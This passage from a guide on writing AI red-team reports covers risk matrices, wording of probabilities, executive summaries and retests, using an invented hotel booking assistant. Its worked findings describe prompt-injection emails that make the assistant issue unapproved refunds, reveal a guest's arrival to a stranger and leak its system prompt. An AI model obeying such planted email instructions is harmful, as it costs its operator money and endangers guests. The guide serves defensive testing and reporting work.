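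Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. The Japanese grid does about as badly if readers go by colour alone. Wherever the company puts the boundaries, every red risk has a higher expected loss than every green one, but a yellow risk can be larger than a red one or smaller than a green one. Colour therefore reliably ranks only red-green pairs, which make up about 7% of all pairs if three of the nine cells are red, one is green and risks are spread evenly over the grid (2 × 3/9 × 1/9).

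### Cox's conditions for a sound grid

Cox identified three conditions a grid must meet to avoid the worst of these errors. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains them.

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** if likelihood and severity both rise gradually, a risk can't jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
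- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size should have the same colour. No grid can achieve this completely, so Cox requires it only at the extremes. A cell is green if its risks overlap in size with those in green cells but not with those in red cells, and the same rule applies to red in reverse. A cell that overlaps with both gets an intermediate colour.

A heat-map cannot be completely consistent with expected loss because its cells are rectangular. A 50% chance of losing €20,000 and a 10% chance of losing €100,000 both have an expected loss of €10,000. All the combinations with that expected loss form a curve that slopes downwards. The curve always cuts through some cells, so those cells contain risks with expected losses both above and below €10,000.

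Cox proved that only one three-colour scheme for a 3×3 grid meets all three conditions. The cell with the highest severity and likelihood is red, the five cells with low severity or low likelihood are green, and the other three are yellow.

The Japanese grid has a different colour in six of its nine cells. It meets the first two conditions but fails the third. For instance, with the boundaries used for X and Y, a risk with low severity and medium likelihood has an expected loss of at most €5,000. No red cell contains a risk below that amount, so the cell should be green, but it is yellow in the Japanese grid. This mistake is fairly harmless, since the company would only give some attention to a small risk.

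Switching to Cox's colours could be worse, because they make every unlikely disaster green, and under the Japanese rules green means the company does nothing. Cox's proof also assumes that severity has an upper limit. If the top level is "more than €100,000", a 9% chance of losing €10 million (an expected loss of €900,000) is green, while a 51% chance of losing €101,000 (about €51,500) is red. Cox's conditions are good for finding faults in a grid, but a grid that passes them isn't necessarily safe to use.

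### What happened in the oil industry

Companies routinely make these mistakes. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2013), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, reviewed 30 papers on oil and gas projects, each presenting a risk matrix as good practice. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. Eight coloured the matrix so that a yellow risk could have a larger expected loss than the red ones. In the researchers' example, a 5% chance of losing $250 million is yellow (an expected loss of $12.5 million), while the largest red risk is a 45% chance of losing $25 million (an expected loss of $11.25 million).

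The way a company numbers its levels can also change the ranking. In most of the papers, the worst level has the highest number, but in five it has the lowest. One example concerns three things that can go wrong while drilling a well. Each has a likelihood and a loss rated from 1 to 6, and the engineers multiply the two ratings.

| Outcome | Likelihood | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Rank | Score if 1 is worst | Rank |
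|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 |
| Problems controlling the well | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | 3 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 |

The blowout moves from last place to first, although the facts have not changed. The Japanese grid avoids this particular problem because it adds the points, and a sum keeps the same order when the scale is reversed.

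It does not avoid the problem of where to put the boundaries. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of the same research, reports that a small change in the ranges can greatly change the priorities. If the company in the earlier example raised its top boundary from €100,000 to €102,000, Y would turn yellow, although the risk had not changed. The top level also hides enormous differences. In the drilling example, a loss of $20 million gets practically the same treatment as one of $50 billion, which is roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout.

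### How people read a risk matrix

A well-designed grid is of little use if readers misunderstand it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes two randomized online experiments that tested how well members of the British public understood such grids. Participants saw one or two invented flood risks, labelled A and B, and answered questions such as which risk had fallen the most. The likelihood and impact scales each had five levels, and each level represented a value five times as great as the one below.

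In the first experiment, 1,426 people answered 18 comparison questions using one of four formats. The average scores were 7.60 with a standard grid, 7.20 with a grid of square cells, 7.75 with a grid whose cells grew larger towards the top right, and 7.21 with a short paragraph of text. On average, people got fewer than half of the questions right in every format. Only the grid with growing cells did significantly better than the text, and the benefit was small.

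The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Some people saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers put the explanation of the levels either in a separate key or directly on the axes (in the text version, within the sentences).

| Format | Explanation | Score out of 18 with labels 1 to 5 | Score out of 18 with labels 1 to 625 |
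|---|---|---|---|
| Standard grid | Separate key | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Standard grid | On the axes | 7.84 | 10.86 |
| Grid with growing cells | Separate key | 7.40 | 10.10 |
| Grid with growing cells | On the axes | 8.36 | 11.05 |
| Text | Separate key | 7.23 | 10.91 |
| Text | In the sentences | 7.09 | 9.19 |

The labels made by far the biggest difference, raising the average from 7.61 to 10.39. Part of this gain was predictable because people could read the answers to questions like "How many times more likely is risk A?" straight off the new labels. But the improvement remained large when the researchers left those questions out. Putting the explanation on the axes seemed to help people who saw a grid, though the evidence is weaker.

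Plain text with good labels and a separate key did about as well as the grids. A grid might have a clearer advantage with twenty findings than with two. Most participants had no experience with risk matrices, so a risk officer might do better. Still, the results give a company little reason to expect a grid to make its risks clear to an executive.

The hotel chain can't copy the labels, since its levels don't rise by a fixed factor, but it can print "10 to 50%" and "€10,000 to €100,000" on the axes instead of only "2" or "medium". Harm to people needs a short example instead of a range, such as "a stranger learns where a guest is staying".

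In two further experiments, Proto and colleagues (2023) found preliminary evidence that people value a reduction in risk more when it crosses a colour boundary. On the Japanese grid, a fix that cuts the likelihood of a severe finding from 11% to 9% turns a red cell yellow, while one that cuts it from 95% to 51% does far more good but leaves the cell red. The University of Cambridge's Winton Centre, in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, advises against colour if the aim is simply to inform. *Color and Risk Evaluation* quotes Proto and colleagues making an exception for grids that show when a company has to act. A red-team heat-map can qualify if the company has tied each colour to an action.

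Many colour-blind readers can't tell red from green, and some executives will print the report in black and white, so every cell needs its colour or action in words as well. Printing the map in grey before sending it out is a quick way to check.

### The case for keeping the map

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists the usual arguments for risk matrices before criticising them. Supporters say that matrices are simple, that their traffic-light colours seem intuitive, that companies have used them for decades, and that they work when there is little data. They add that a matrix gives departments a shared language and makes people discuss risks they would otherwise ignore.

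Most of the work goes into rating the findings. Once the owner has the ratings, a matrix is quick to draw, but a table takes no longer.

The claim about a shared language is weaker. Cox points out that choosing the levels takes judgement, so two users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. They may then agree that red means urgent but disagree about which risks are red. Written definitions and examples reduce this problem, but they work equally well without a grid.

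The best argument for a heat-map is that it prompts discussion. Thomas and colleagues, who want the industry to abandon matrices, concede in a footnote that using one may be better than doing nothing, because any method that gets people talking about risks will help. But the hotel chain's two raters settled their disagreement about F-2 by comparing and discussing their ratings before anyone had drawn a map.

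Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk. That doesn't prove they never do, but most of the benefits that supporters describe come from rating and discussing the findings. The map itself adds a half-page overview, which is useful in a meeting as long as nobody uses the colours alone to decide what to fix first.

### Repairs and alternatives

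A company that keeps the heat-map should add a separate flag for catastrophic outcomes, such as a death, the failure of the business or irreversible harm. A flagged finding goes to a named executive whatever its colour. That way, the executive sees even an unlikely disaster, which scores 4 on the Japanese grid and would be green on Cox's. F-2 should be flagged because it could put a guest in physical danger.

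The company should also not let anyone count the findings in each colour as if they were equal. The Japanese sample would have six yellow entries and two green ones, but these come from only three weaknesses. Splitting a finding in two raises the count without adding any danger, and merging two findings lowers it, which looks like progress. A company that reports cutting its red findings from four to two may have fixed only the two least serious ones.

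Numbers are a better basis than colours for decisions about financial losses. *Risk Matrices, Lie Factors, Misconceptions, and Other Obstacles to Measuring Risk*, a chapter of a book on measuring cybersecurity risk, recommends replacing each part of the matrix with a quantitative estimate. The owner would give a probability instead of "medium likelihood" and a range of losses instead of "high severity".

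If the owner can't estimate a probability, a few scenarios will at least show what the loss depends on. The table below uses the 35% success rate of procedure A, the most successful refund email. It assumes that each success costs the full €200, that the live system behaves like the staging copy, and that nobody notices the fraud.

| Invented scenario for F-1 | Emails | Expected refunds | Expected loss |
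|---|---|---|---|
| One guest sends the email ten times | 10 | 3.5 | €700 |
| Thirty guests send it ten times each | 300 | 105 | €21,000 |
| The method spreads online | 5,000 | 1,750 | €350,000 |

These losses fall on three levels of the money scale used for X and Y. With 20 attempts, the true success rate could be from about 18% to 57%, but that uncertainty would change each loss by less than a factor of two, while the number of emails changes it by a factor of 500. The hotel chain would therefore learn more by finding out how quickly its finance department would notice a run of refunds than by paying for another hundred attempts.

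Expected losses have limits too. Multiplying a probability by a sum of money makes sense for refunds, but a guest's safety has no sensible price. An average can also hide a loss that the company couldn't survive, so the owner should look at the worst scenario as well.

For most red-team reports, a ranked table is the best main display. It has room for the reasons behind the order, and it can include money, harm to people and untested attacks without converting them into one score. The hotel chain's might look like this:

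| Order | Finding | Chance within six months | Possible loss or harm | Catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F-1: unapproved refunds | Over 50% | From €700 to €350,000, depending on how many people try | No |
| 2 | F-2: disclosure of a booking | 10 to 50%, with weak evidence | A stranger finds a guest who is hiding from him | Yes |
| 3 | F-3: disclosure of the system prompt | Over 50% | No direct harm; helps an attacker write refund emails | No |
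| Not ranked | Card-number requests from a hijacked assistant | Not tested | Guests lose money to fraud, possibly in large numbers | Executive to decide before release |
| Not ranked | Instructions planted by an employee | Not tested | Refunds or disclosures that look like normal business | Executive to decide before release |

The two untested attacks have no rank because any number would be a guess. They should stay in the table, even if you have to cut the rest to fit on a page.

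## The executive risk summary in plain language

The ranked table puts the findings in order, but an executive with ten minutes also needs to know how far to trust them and what to decide. A one-page summary should cover:

- the decision the executive has to take, and the deadline for it
- what the team attacked, and when
- the worst things that could happen, and to whom
- how likely each of them is over a stated period
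- how sure the team is, and why
- what the team did not test, especially any attack it considered dangerous

The summary opens with the decision its readers need to make, so that someone who stops after two lines still knows they have to respond. Two or three risks are usually enough, since the findings table lists the rest.

A template designed for another purpose may leave out information an executive needs. SysReptor's template for an AI red-teaming exam has a non-technical overview of the scope, the outcome and the main weaknesses, followed by the attackers' path from machine to machine. This suits an examiner, but an executive has little use for the path, and the template has no place for likelihood, confidence, untested areas or a decision.

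### From a finding to a risk sentence

Engineers tend to name a finding after the method of attack, but an executive needs a description of an event. The writer can write one by answering five questions.

1. **Actor:** who would have a reason to do this?
2. **Action:** what would that person do, in everyday words? People "send an email"; they don't "inject a payload".
3. **Consequence:** who would lose what?
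4. **Frequency:** how often did it work in the tests, and how likely is it in real use?
5. **Condition:** what else has to be true for it to happen?

The answers may take more than one sentence. For the booking assistant, they give these results:

| Finding | Technical version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| F-1 | Indirect prompt injection via email causes unauthorised refund-tool calls (success rate 15%, n = 60) | A guest could email us and get back up to €200 that we don't owe. In tests, 9 of 60 hostile emails triggered a refund. We think there is a more than 50% chance of this happening within six months, provided that such emails get past our spam filter. |
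| F-2 | Disclosure of third-party booking data to an unauthenticated sender (success rate 3%, n = 60) | Someone looking for a particular guest could email us and learn when that guest arrives. This worked in 2 of 60 tests. We put the chance at 10 to 50% within six months, because the assistant lets people keep trying. |
| F-3 | System prompt leakage (success rate 80%, n = 60) | Anyone curious could get the assistant to reveal the instructions we gave it. This worked in 48 of 60 tests, and we think there is a more than 50% chance of it within six months. It does no direct harm as long as nobody puts a password in the instructions. |

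The hotel chain should worry about a dishonest guest rather than a stranger, because refunds go to the card that paid for the booking and a stranger would gain nothing. Before the tests, the chain could fairly have described the danger as a stranger emailing and receiving €200. The distinction matters to the executive because the chain knows its guests' names and may be able to recover the money.

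The writer should keep the two frequencies apart, or an executive could take "15%" for the chance that the chain will lose money.

Listing every condition would obscure the danger, so the summary should include only those that could change the decision. The spam filter is one of these because nobody has tested it.

The writer can check the summary by showing it to a colleague in another department and asking what could happen, to whom and how often. If the colleague answers incorrectly, the writer should rewrite the unclear sentence instead of explaining it.

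### The summary page of the Japanese sample

The Japan AI Safety Institute's sample final report has a one-page executive summary on its fourth slide. It lists the three weaknesses in technical terms, such as prompt injection and "prompt leaking", and then five possible measures, such as a multi-layered defence against requests to disclose the prompt. It doesn't explain what the chatbot does, who uses it or who could be harmed, and it leaves out the report's ratings.

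The institute waits until slide 24, the last one with any content, to report what an executive most needs to know: the team found no high-risk weakness, and no measure is urgent. An executive who stopped at slide 4 could reasonably expect three serious weaknesses and five expensive projects.

The following version has about 120 words and uses only facts from the sample:

> We attacked the chatbot that our employees already use for security work. We found no high-risk weakness and nothing that needs urgent repair. If someone uploads a confidential document by mistake, other employees could find it through the chatbot (medium risk). An employee could also make the chatbot break its rules and produce harmful text, though staff check its answers before customers see them (medium risk). The chatbot may reveal part of its hidden instructions (low risk). We did not prove every attack in full, and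 other weaknesses may exist. We did not test whether the chatbot's answers are true or whether it enforces document permissions. Management must decide whether to fix the two medium risks now or at the next replacement.

The rewrite is still incomplete because the sample gives no deadline for the decision, no likelihood over a stated period and no confidence level. The phrase "no high-risk weakness" also depends on doubtful feasibility ratings for prompt injection. A real company should settle those ratings before it uses the phrase in the second sentence of its summary.

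### How readers understand "unlikely"

Writers like words such as "unlikely" because they sound natural and don't imply precision. But the writer and reader may have very different probabilities in mind without noticing.

The best-known experiments on this use reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC gives each of its probability terms a numerical meaning. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 people from a university community to read 13 sentences, nearly all taken or adapted from an IPCC report, and estimate the probability that the authors meant. One group saw only the words, another could also open a table of definitions, and a third saw a numerical range beside each term.

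| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | More than 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | More than 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the median reader treated "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as the same thing. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean a chance below 70%. Adding numbers to the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%, so misunderstanding was still common. Some sentences contained awkward double negatives, though the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

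*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numbers beside the words again helped, and it also made people's interpretations of the terms more alike across languages. If executives read a red-team report the same way, they will overestimate the probability of dangers the team calls very unlikely and underestimate the probability of those it calls very likely.

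A table of definitions in an appendix does little to prevent this. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested sentences from US intelligence reports on 924 members of the public and measured how far each reader's range for a term overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% when the official range followed the term in brackets. A link to the definitions, or a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, made little difference. The researchers note that in an earlier online survey, participants opened the linked table only about one time in eight. The writer should therefore print the numbers every time a term appears, even if this looks repetitive.

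The range should be as narrow as the evidence allows and no narrower, because readers respond to its width, and a falsely precise range would make them too confident. In the 2009 experiment, participants who saw "likely" with a range of only ten percentage points typically considered a 19-point range of values possible, compared with 32 points for those who saw the IPCC's full range.

Budescu and colleagues also point out that the event itself may be vague. Readers of "a large abrupt change is very unlikely" can disagree about both the probability and what counts as large. "A serious data leak is unlikely" has the same problem, which the writer can avoid by describing a specific event, such as "a stranger learns when a named guest arrives."

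The choice of word can also affect what readers think about. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues asked people to complete a sentence about a possible flood. When the sentence called the flood "unlikely", 91% gave a reason why it would not happen. With "a small probability", only 43% did, although both groups put the chance at between 15 and 19% on average. In later experiments, readers tended to think forecasts with "unlikely" had less scientific agreement and weaker evidence behind them. A numerical range drew attention to the possible event much as "a small probability" did.

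These experiments were about climate, and in one of them the wording didn't affect how concerned people felt. Still, "a small chance" seems the safer wording for a rare but severe danger, because the executive has to think about what would happen if it came true.

### An official scale

British intelligence analysts use a standard set of terms called the Probability Yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the terms these approximate meanings:

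| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

The analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They briefly explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. The booking assistant's ratings already include confidence levels with reasons, but not ways to reduce the uncertainty. For F-2, the raters could add that more runs would narrow the range.

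The terms themselves suit the booking assistant less well. The raters put F-2 at 10 to 50%, which spans "highly unlikely" to "realistic possibility", so choosing one term would overstate what they know. The hotel chain should keep its own three levels.

A likelihood term also needs a time period. A refund attack that is "unlikely" within a month could be almost certain within two years. The UK's National Risk Register uses the yardstick for malicious risks such as cyber attacks, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* sets the period at two years.

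### "9 in 60 emails"

Percentages can mislead readers who don't know what the percentages refer to. In *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?*, Gigerenzer and Galesic describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that a drug gave them a "30-50% chance of developing a sexual problem". He meant that three to five in every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

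Gigerenzer and Galesic then asked 190 adults in Berlin what the warning meant. Between 65 and 78% of the younger adults understood it as the psychiatrist intended, depending on how good they were with numbers. Among those over 60, only 33 to 38% did.

"There is a 15% chance of an unapproved refund" is unclear because it could mean 15% of emails, guests, refunds or days. "9 of the 60 hostile emails that we sent triggered a refund" is much harder to misread. Without the word "hostile", a reader might think that about one guest in seven gets an undeserved refund.

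"Simple frequency" is a more accurate name for a figure like "9 in 60" than the commonly used "natural frequency". Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reserve "natural frequencies" for sets of related counts drawn from one group of patients, for use in calculations with Bayes' theorem.

Frequencies can also distort how large a risk seems. In their review of research on health information, Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a risk seems larger as "1 in X" than as a percentage or as a rate such as "10 in 100". They found no difference between percentages and rates, but *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that percentages made a risk seem smallest, "x out of 100" larger and "1 in x" larger still. It suggests giving a percentage and a frequency together. A red team can avoid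 most of the problem by writing every finding in the same form, such as "9 of 60 (15%)", and not switching to "1 in 7" to make one finding seem more urgent.

Simple frequencies don't suit the likelihood in real use, though. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends stating a time interval and the group a number refers to, as in "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". The chance that someone exploits F-1 in the next six months has no such group, because those six months happen only once.

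Gigerenzer and Galesic address the same difficulty in weather forecasts by explaining a 30% chance of rain as rain on 30% of the days for which forecasters make this prediction. The hotel chain could similarly explain "high likelihood" as "we expect more than half of the dangers with this rating to happen within six months if we do nothing". This definition is clear, but the chain would need many ratings before it could check whether they are accurate.

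### Common distortions

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

A single overall score can hide a remaining risk. The three booking findings have a combined success rate of 33%, so a supplier could announce that the assistant "resisted 67% of attacks". If engineers then stopped it from revealing its system prompt, the score would rise to 94%, but guests could still get refunds just as before.

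A count of fixed findings doesn't show how severe the remaining ones are. "Engineers have fixed two of the three findings" would be true even if the refund weakness were the one still open, so the summary should name the findings that remain open.

Writing "no critical issues" without the scope of the test can mislead readers. The hotel chain could truthfully write that the test found no way to make the assistant ask guests for their card numbers, even if nobody tried. Any reassuring sentence needs to include how many attacks the testers tried and what kind. If they tried none, the writer should delete the sentence.

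If the summary reproduces a friendly email in which the assistant tells a stranger that a named guest arrives on Friday, readers will remember the email and forget that 58 of the 60 attempts failed. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that stories about people who suffered a harm make the harm seem more probable. Stories were also one of only three presentation effects with moderate or strong evidence that they influence what people do or intend to do. F-2 deserves attention because of what could happen to the guest, not because the email is frightening. A short transcript can help an executive understand an attack, and it is acceptable if the number of failures appears beside it and the team chose a typical success instead of the most alarming one.

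The draft gives F-1 a "high likelihood (more than 50% within six months)", but after the product manager objects, the final version softens this to "elevated but manageable". Nobody has found new evidence, and the new words have no defined meaning. Ratings can change for good reasons. For example, if the finance department caught a run of dummy refunds in a test, the raters could lower the severity because the department's checks would limit the losses. The UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards* require intelligence analysts to state how their key judgements differ from those they published before. A red-team report should do the same for changes between the draft and the final version.

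### Who approves changes

In the Japanese sample, a six-person project team writes the final report. Three of the six also manage the chatbot's development and provision, so they have something to lose from an unfavorable summary. The attackers' listed duties end with the results report, so none of them is assigned to check the summary.

For the booking assistant, the lead tester should confirm that every fact in the summary matches the results report. The two raters should approve any change to a rating, including rewording that makes it sound milder. The risk officer then approves the whole summary. The product owner may point out errors and suggest changes but can't approve them, and the executive making the decision shouldn't edit the summary at all.

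If the lead tester still disagrees with a change, the summary page should give the reason in one sentence, because the executive may never open the appendix. A small company may not have all these people, but it can ask someone outside the product team to approve the text.

### Summaries written by AI

Some red-teaming tools now generate the summary automatically. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Summary for AI Red Teaming Scans* describes a 2026 feature that summarizes the configuration, key risks and their implications at the end of each automated scan. The company says this "eliminates the need for manual interpretation of technical data" and puts the risks in terms that executives understand. According to its *AI Red Teaming Executive Reports*, the summary is also included in the company's PDF for executives.

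A language model can probably turn a list of findings into readable prose faster than most engineers, but the promise that it can also interpret them goes too far. A scan of the booking assistant would not reveal that refunds go back to the original card or that the finance department never sees dummy payments. Both facts affect what the executive should do, and a model can use them only if someone supplies them.

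Red-team logs are full of text written to make a model misbehave, and a model used to summarise them might follow some of it. It is safer to give that model the finished findings and scope, without the attack text.

A person then has to check the draft. Omissions are the hardest errors to notice, since a fluent page looks complete. The reviewer should therefore start from the table of findings and the list of untested areas, and confirm that every severe finding and every dangerous untested attack appears on the page. After that, the reviewer should:

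- compare each number with the logs, including what it is a share of
- look for consequences that the team only inferred but the draft presents as results, since models often overrate severity when they read such reports
- restore any rating or probability that the model has paraphrased
- confirm that the decision and the deadline are the company's own
- remove attack text and personal data

The risk officer approves the result as if a colleague had written it.

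### A one-page summary for the booking assistant

The details are invented and follow on from the earlier samples.

> **Booking assistant 2.3: summary of the red-team test**
>
> Version 1, 23 October 2026. The lead tester checked the facts, and the risk officer approved the text.
>
> **Decisions needed by 30 October 2026**
>
> 1. Should a member of staff approve every refund? We recommend yes. Guests would wait longer for their money.
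> 2. Should we switch off booking look-ups until engineers fix the second danger below? We recommend yes. Staff would answer booking questions themselves.
> 3. Should we release version 2.3 before anyone has tested two dangerous attacks, or wait?
>
> **What we tested**
>
> Two testers attacked a copy of the assistant by email from 5 to 16 October 2026. All the guests were invented, and no real money moved.
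>
> **What could happen if we change nothing**
>
> 1. *A guest gets back up to €200 that we don't owe, possibly many times.* In tests, 9 of 60 hostile emails (15%) triggered a refund on someone's booking, and no alert appeared. We did not try it with a sender's own booking but expect it to work. The likelihood is high (more than 50% within six months). We could lose about €700 if one guest does this and €350,000 if the method spreads online. Our confidence is medium, because we did not test the spam filter or the finance department's checks.
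> 2. *A stranger learns when a named guest arrives.* A guest hiding from a violent former partner could be hurt or killed. This worked in 2 of 60 tests (3%). The likelihood is medium (10 to 50% within six months), because people can keep trying. Our confidence is low, because we saw only two successes.
> 3. *Anyone can read the instructions we gave the assistant.* This worked in 48 of 60 tests (80%), and the likelihood is high. The instructions contain no passwords or guest details, so the direct harm is low, but they could help someone write a refund email. Our confidence is high.
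>
> **What we did not test**
>
> A hijacked assistant might ask guests for their card numbers, and an employee might plant instructions in a booking record. Either could be serious, and we can't say how likely they are. We tested Spanish only for refunds, and did not test French or German.
>
> These results expire on 16 April 2027, or earlier if the assistant changes.

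## Recommendations, retests and who may see the report

The one-page summary lists three decisions for the hotel chain's executive to make by 30 October 2026. If the executive says yes to the first, one person has to change how the booking assistant pays refunds, and a different person has to check whether the change worked. The recommendations give each person's task and deadline.

### What makes a recommendation usable

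"Improve prompt injection defences" is almost useless as a recommendation, because it doesn't name the part to change or the person who should change it. A usable recommendation for F-1, the refund weakness, might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | The refund tool checks the amount, but not whether the hotel owes the guest a refund |
| Change | The tool holds every refund until a member of staff approves it |
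| Owner | Product owner of the booking assistant, by name |
| Date | Live by 6 November 2026; retest by 20 November |
| Expected reduction | Likelihood of an unapproved refund falls from high (more than 50% within six months) to low (under 10%) |
| Side effects | Guests wait up to one working day for their money; staff spend about two hours a day on approvals |

The expected reduction gives the retest a prediction to check. Without one, the owner can present any improvement as a success. The attackers can easily forget a fix's side effects because they don't have to run the service afterwards. If the report leaves out the side effects, the product owner will discover them after the launch and may quietly switch the fix off.

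The sample final report from the Japan AI Safety Institute gives no owner or date for any of its fixes. It has one row for technical measures and one for process measures under each weakness, but the process row is blank for prompt injection and for the possible disclosure of the system prompt. The process row for confidential documents lists a mechanism that checks users' access rights, but that is another technical measure.

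The sample report recommends no changes to how people work, although the institute advises companies in its guide to consider them. Confidential documents get into the document store when an employee uploads them by mistake, so a second employee could check each upload. The company also relies on staff to catch harmful answers before customers see them, and it could test whether they do.

### Limiting permissions or filtering text

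The hotel chain could fix F-1 by requiring staff approval for refunds or by filtering out emails that seem to contain instructions for the assistant.

| | Filter on emails | Staff approval |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Which text reaches the model | What the assistant can do alone |
| If an email fools the model | The assistant pays the refund | The refund waits for a person |
| How an attacker gets past it | By rewording the email | By making the request look genuine to staff |
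| Main side effect | It blocks some honest guests | Refunds take longer |
| Effect on F-2, disclosure of a booking | May reduce it | None |

Approval is the better main defence because it still works when the model fails. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that many weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, so red teams should promote designs that don't depend on a perfectly secure model. They compare these weaknesses to Spectre, a family of processor flaws that the industry can't remove entirely. The industry patches known attacks, makes new ones harder to carry out and adds other layers of defence.

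A filter is still useful as one of those layers. It could keep obvious attacks out of the approval queue and might stop some attempts to obtain another guest's booking. But the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that such defences need continuous tuning, so the recommendation should include the cost of maintaining the filter.

Sinha and colleagues also recommend recording an unfixable weakness as a class and each specific attack on it as a separate entry. For the hotel chain, the class is "the model follows instructions in emails". Engineers may be able to close F-1, but the class stays open and will matter again when somebody gives the assistant a new tool.

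### Emergency, provisional and fundamental measures

The Japanese guide tells companies to introduce measures in stages (emergency, provisional and fundamental) and to combine preventive, detective and reactive ones. Preventive measures stop an attack, detective measures reveal it, and reactive measures limit the damage afterwards. For F-1, the plan could look like this:

| Stage | Preventive | Detective | Reactive |
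|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency: 7 October 2026 | Switch off the live refund tool | Check recent refunds for signs of fraud | Stop suspicious refunds that the bank has not yet paid |
| Provisional: 6 November 2026 | Staff approve every refund | Alert after three refund requests from one sender | Written procedure for recovering money from a guest |
| Fundamental: 31 January 2027 | The tool checks the booking system to see whether the hotel owes a refund | Automatic daily comparison of refunds with cancellations and complaints | One control that stops all refunds at once |

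Of the recommended measures, only the fundamental preventive one removes the cause. Staff approval makes up for the missing check but takes staff time every day. The plan should give provisional measures an end date because they otherwise tend to become permanent.

### How to retest a system that varies

Under the Japanese guide, the owner follows up by checking the settings, reviewing documents or, if necessary, attacking the system again. Checking the settings shows whether engineers installed a filter, but not how many hostile emails get through it.

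The guide also calls for the red team to disband once management has approved the improvement plan. The company may not have made the changes by then, so the people who know the attacks best could be gone before the retest. The original contract should reserve a few days of their time for it.

A retest should repeat the original attacks, add new variants, keep the same counting rule and check ordinary use. Repeating the original attacks shows whether the results have changed, and adding variants shows whether the fix stops more than the wording engineers have already seen. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used a similar method to build automated tests for its image generator DALL-E 3, having GPT-4 write more prompts based on those of human testers.

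Suppose the hotel chain decides that staff approval is too slow and tries an email filter on the staging copy instead. The testers get these invented results:

| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The three original emails, 20 attempts each | 9 of 60 led to a refund | 1 of 60 led to a refund |
| Three new emails written to get past the filter, 20 attempts each | 11 of 60 led to a refund | 7 of 60 led to a refund |
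| 100 genuine refund requests | 97 handled correctly | 88 handled correctly |

The first row is good evidence that the filter works against the original emails. If the filter made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur less than 2% of the time. The size of the improvement is less certain. The success rate could have fallen by about 3 to 25 percentage points, and the remaining rate could be as high as 9%.

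These figures treat all attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Seven of the nine original successes came from procedure A. If the one remaining success also did, the success rate for that email fell from 7 in 20 to 1 in 20, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

The result doesn't justify calling F-1 fixed. At a rate of 1 in 60, someone who sends 100 emails has about an 81% chance of getting at least one refund, if the tries are independent.

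The second row is more worrying, because chance could easily explain a fall from 11 to 7. The filter may mostly recognise the old wording. The testers ran the new emails on both versions because comparing the results with the original nine successes would have mixed up the filter's effect with the effect of better emails.

The third row shows that the filter caused nine more failures per 100 genuine requests. If 1,000 guests a month ask for refunds they are owed, about 90 more of them will have to write again or phone. The chain should record F-1 as "reduced", leave its likelihood at high and go back to staff approval.

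The October result is a fair baseline only if the rest of the system is unchanged. If the provider has updated the model since then, the testers should rerun the original emails both with and without the filter.

Changing the counting rule can also distort the comparison. If the filter stopped 50 of the 60 original emails and a tester left those out of the count, the success rate would be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 60.

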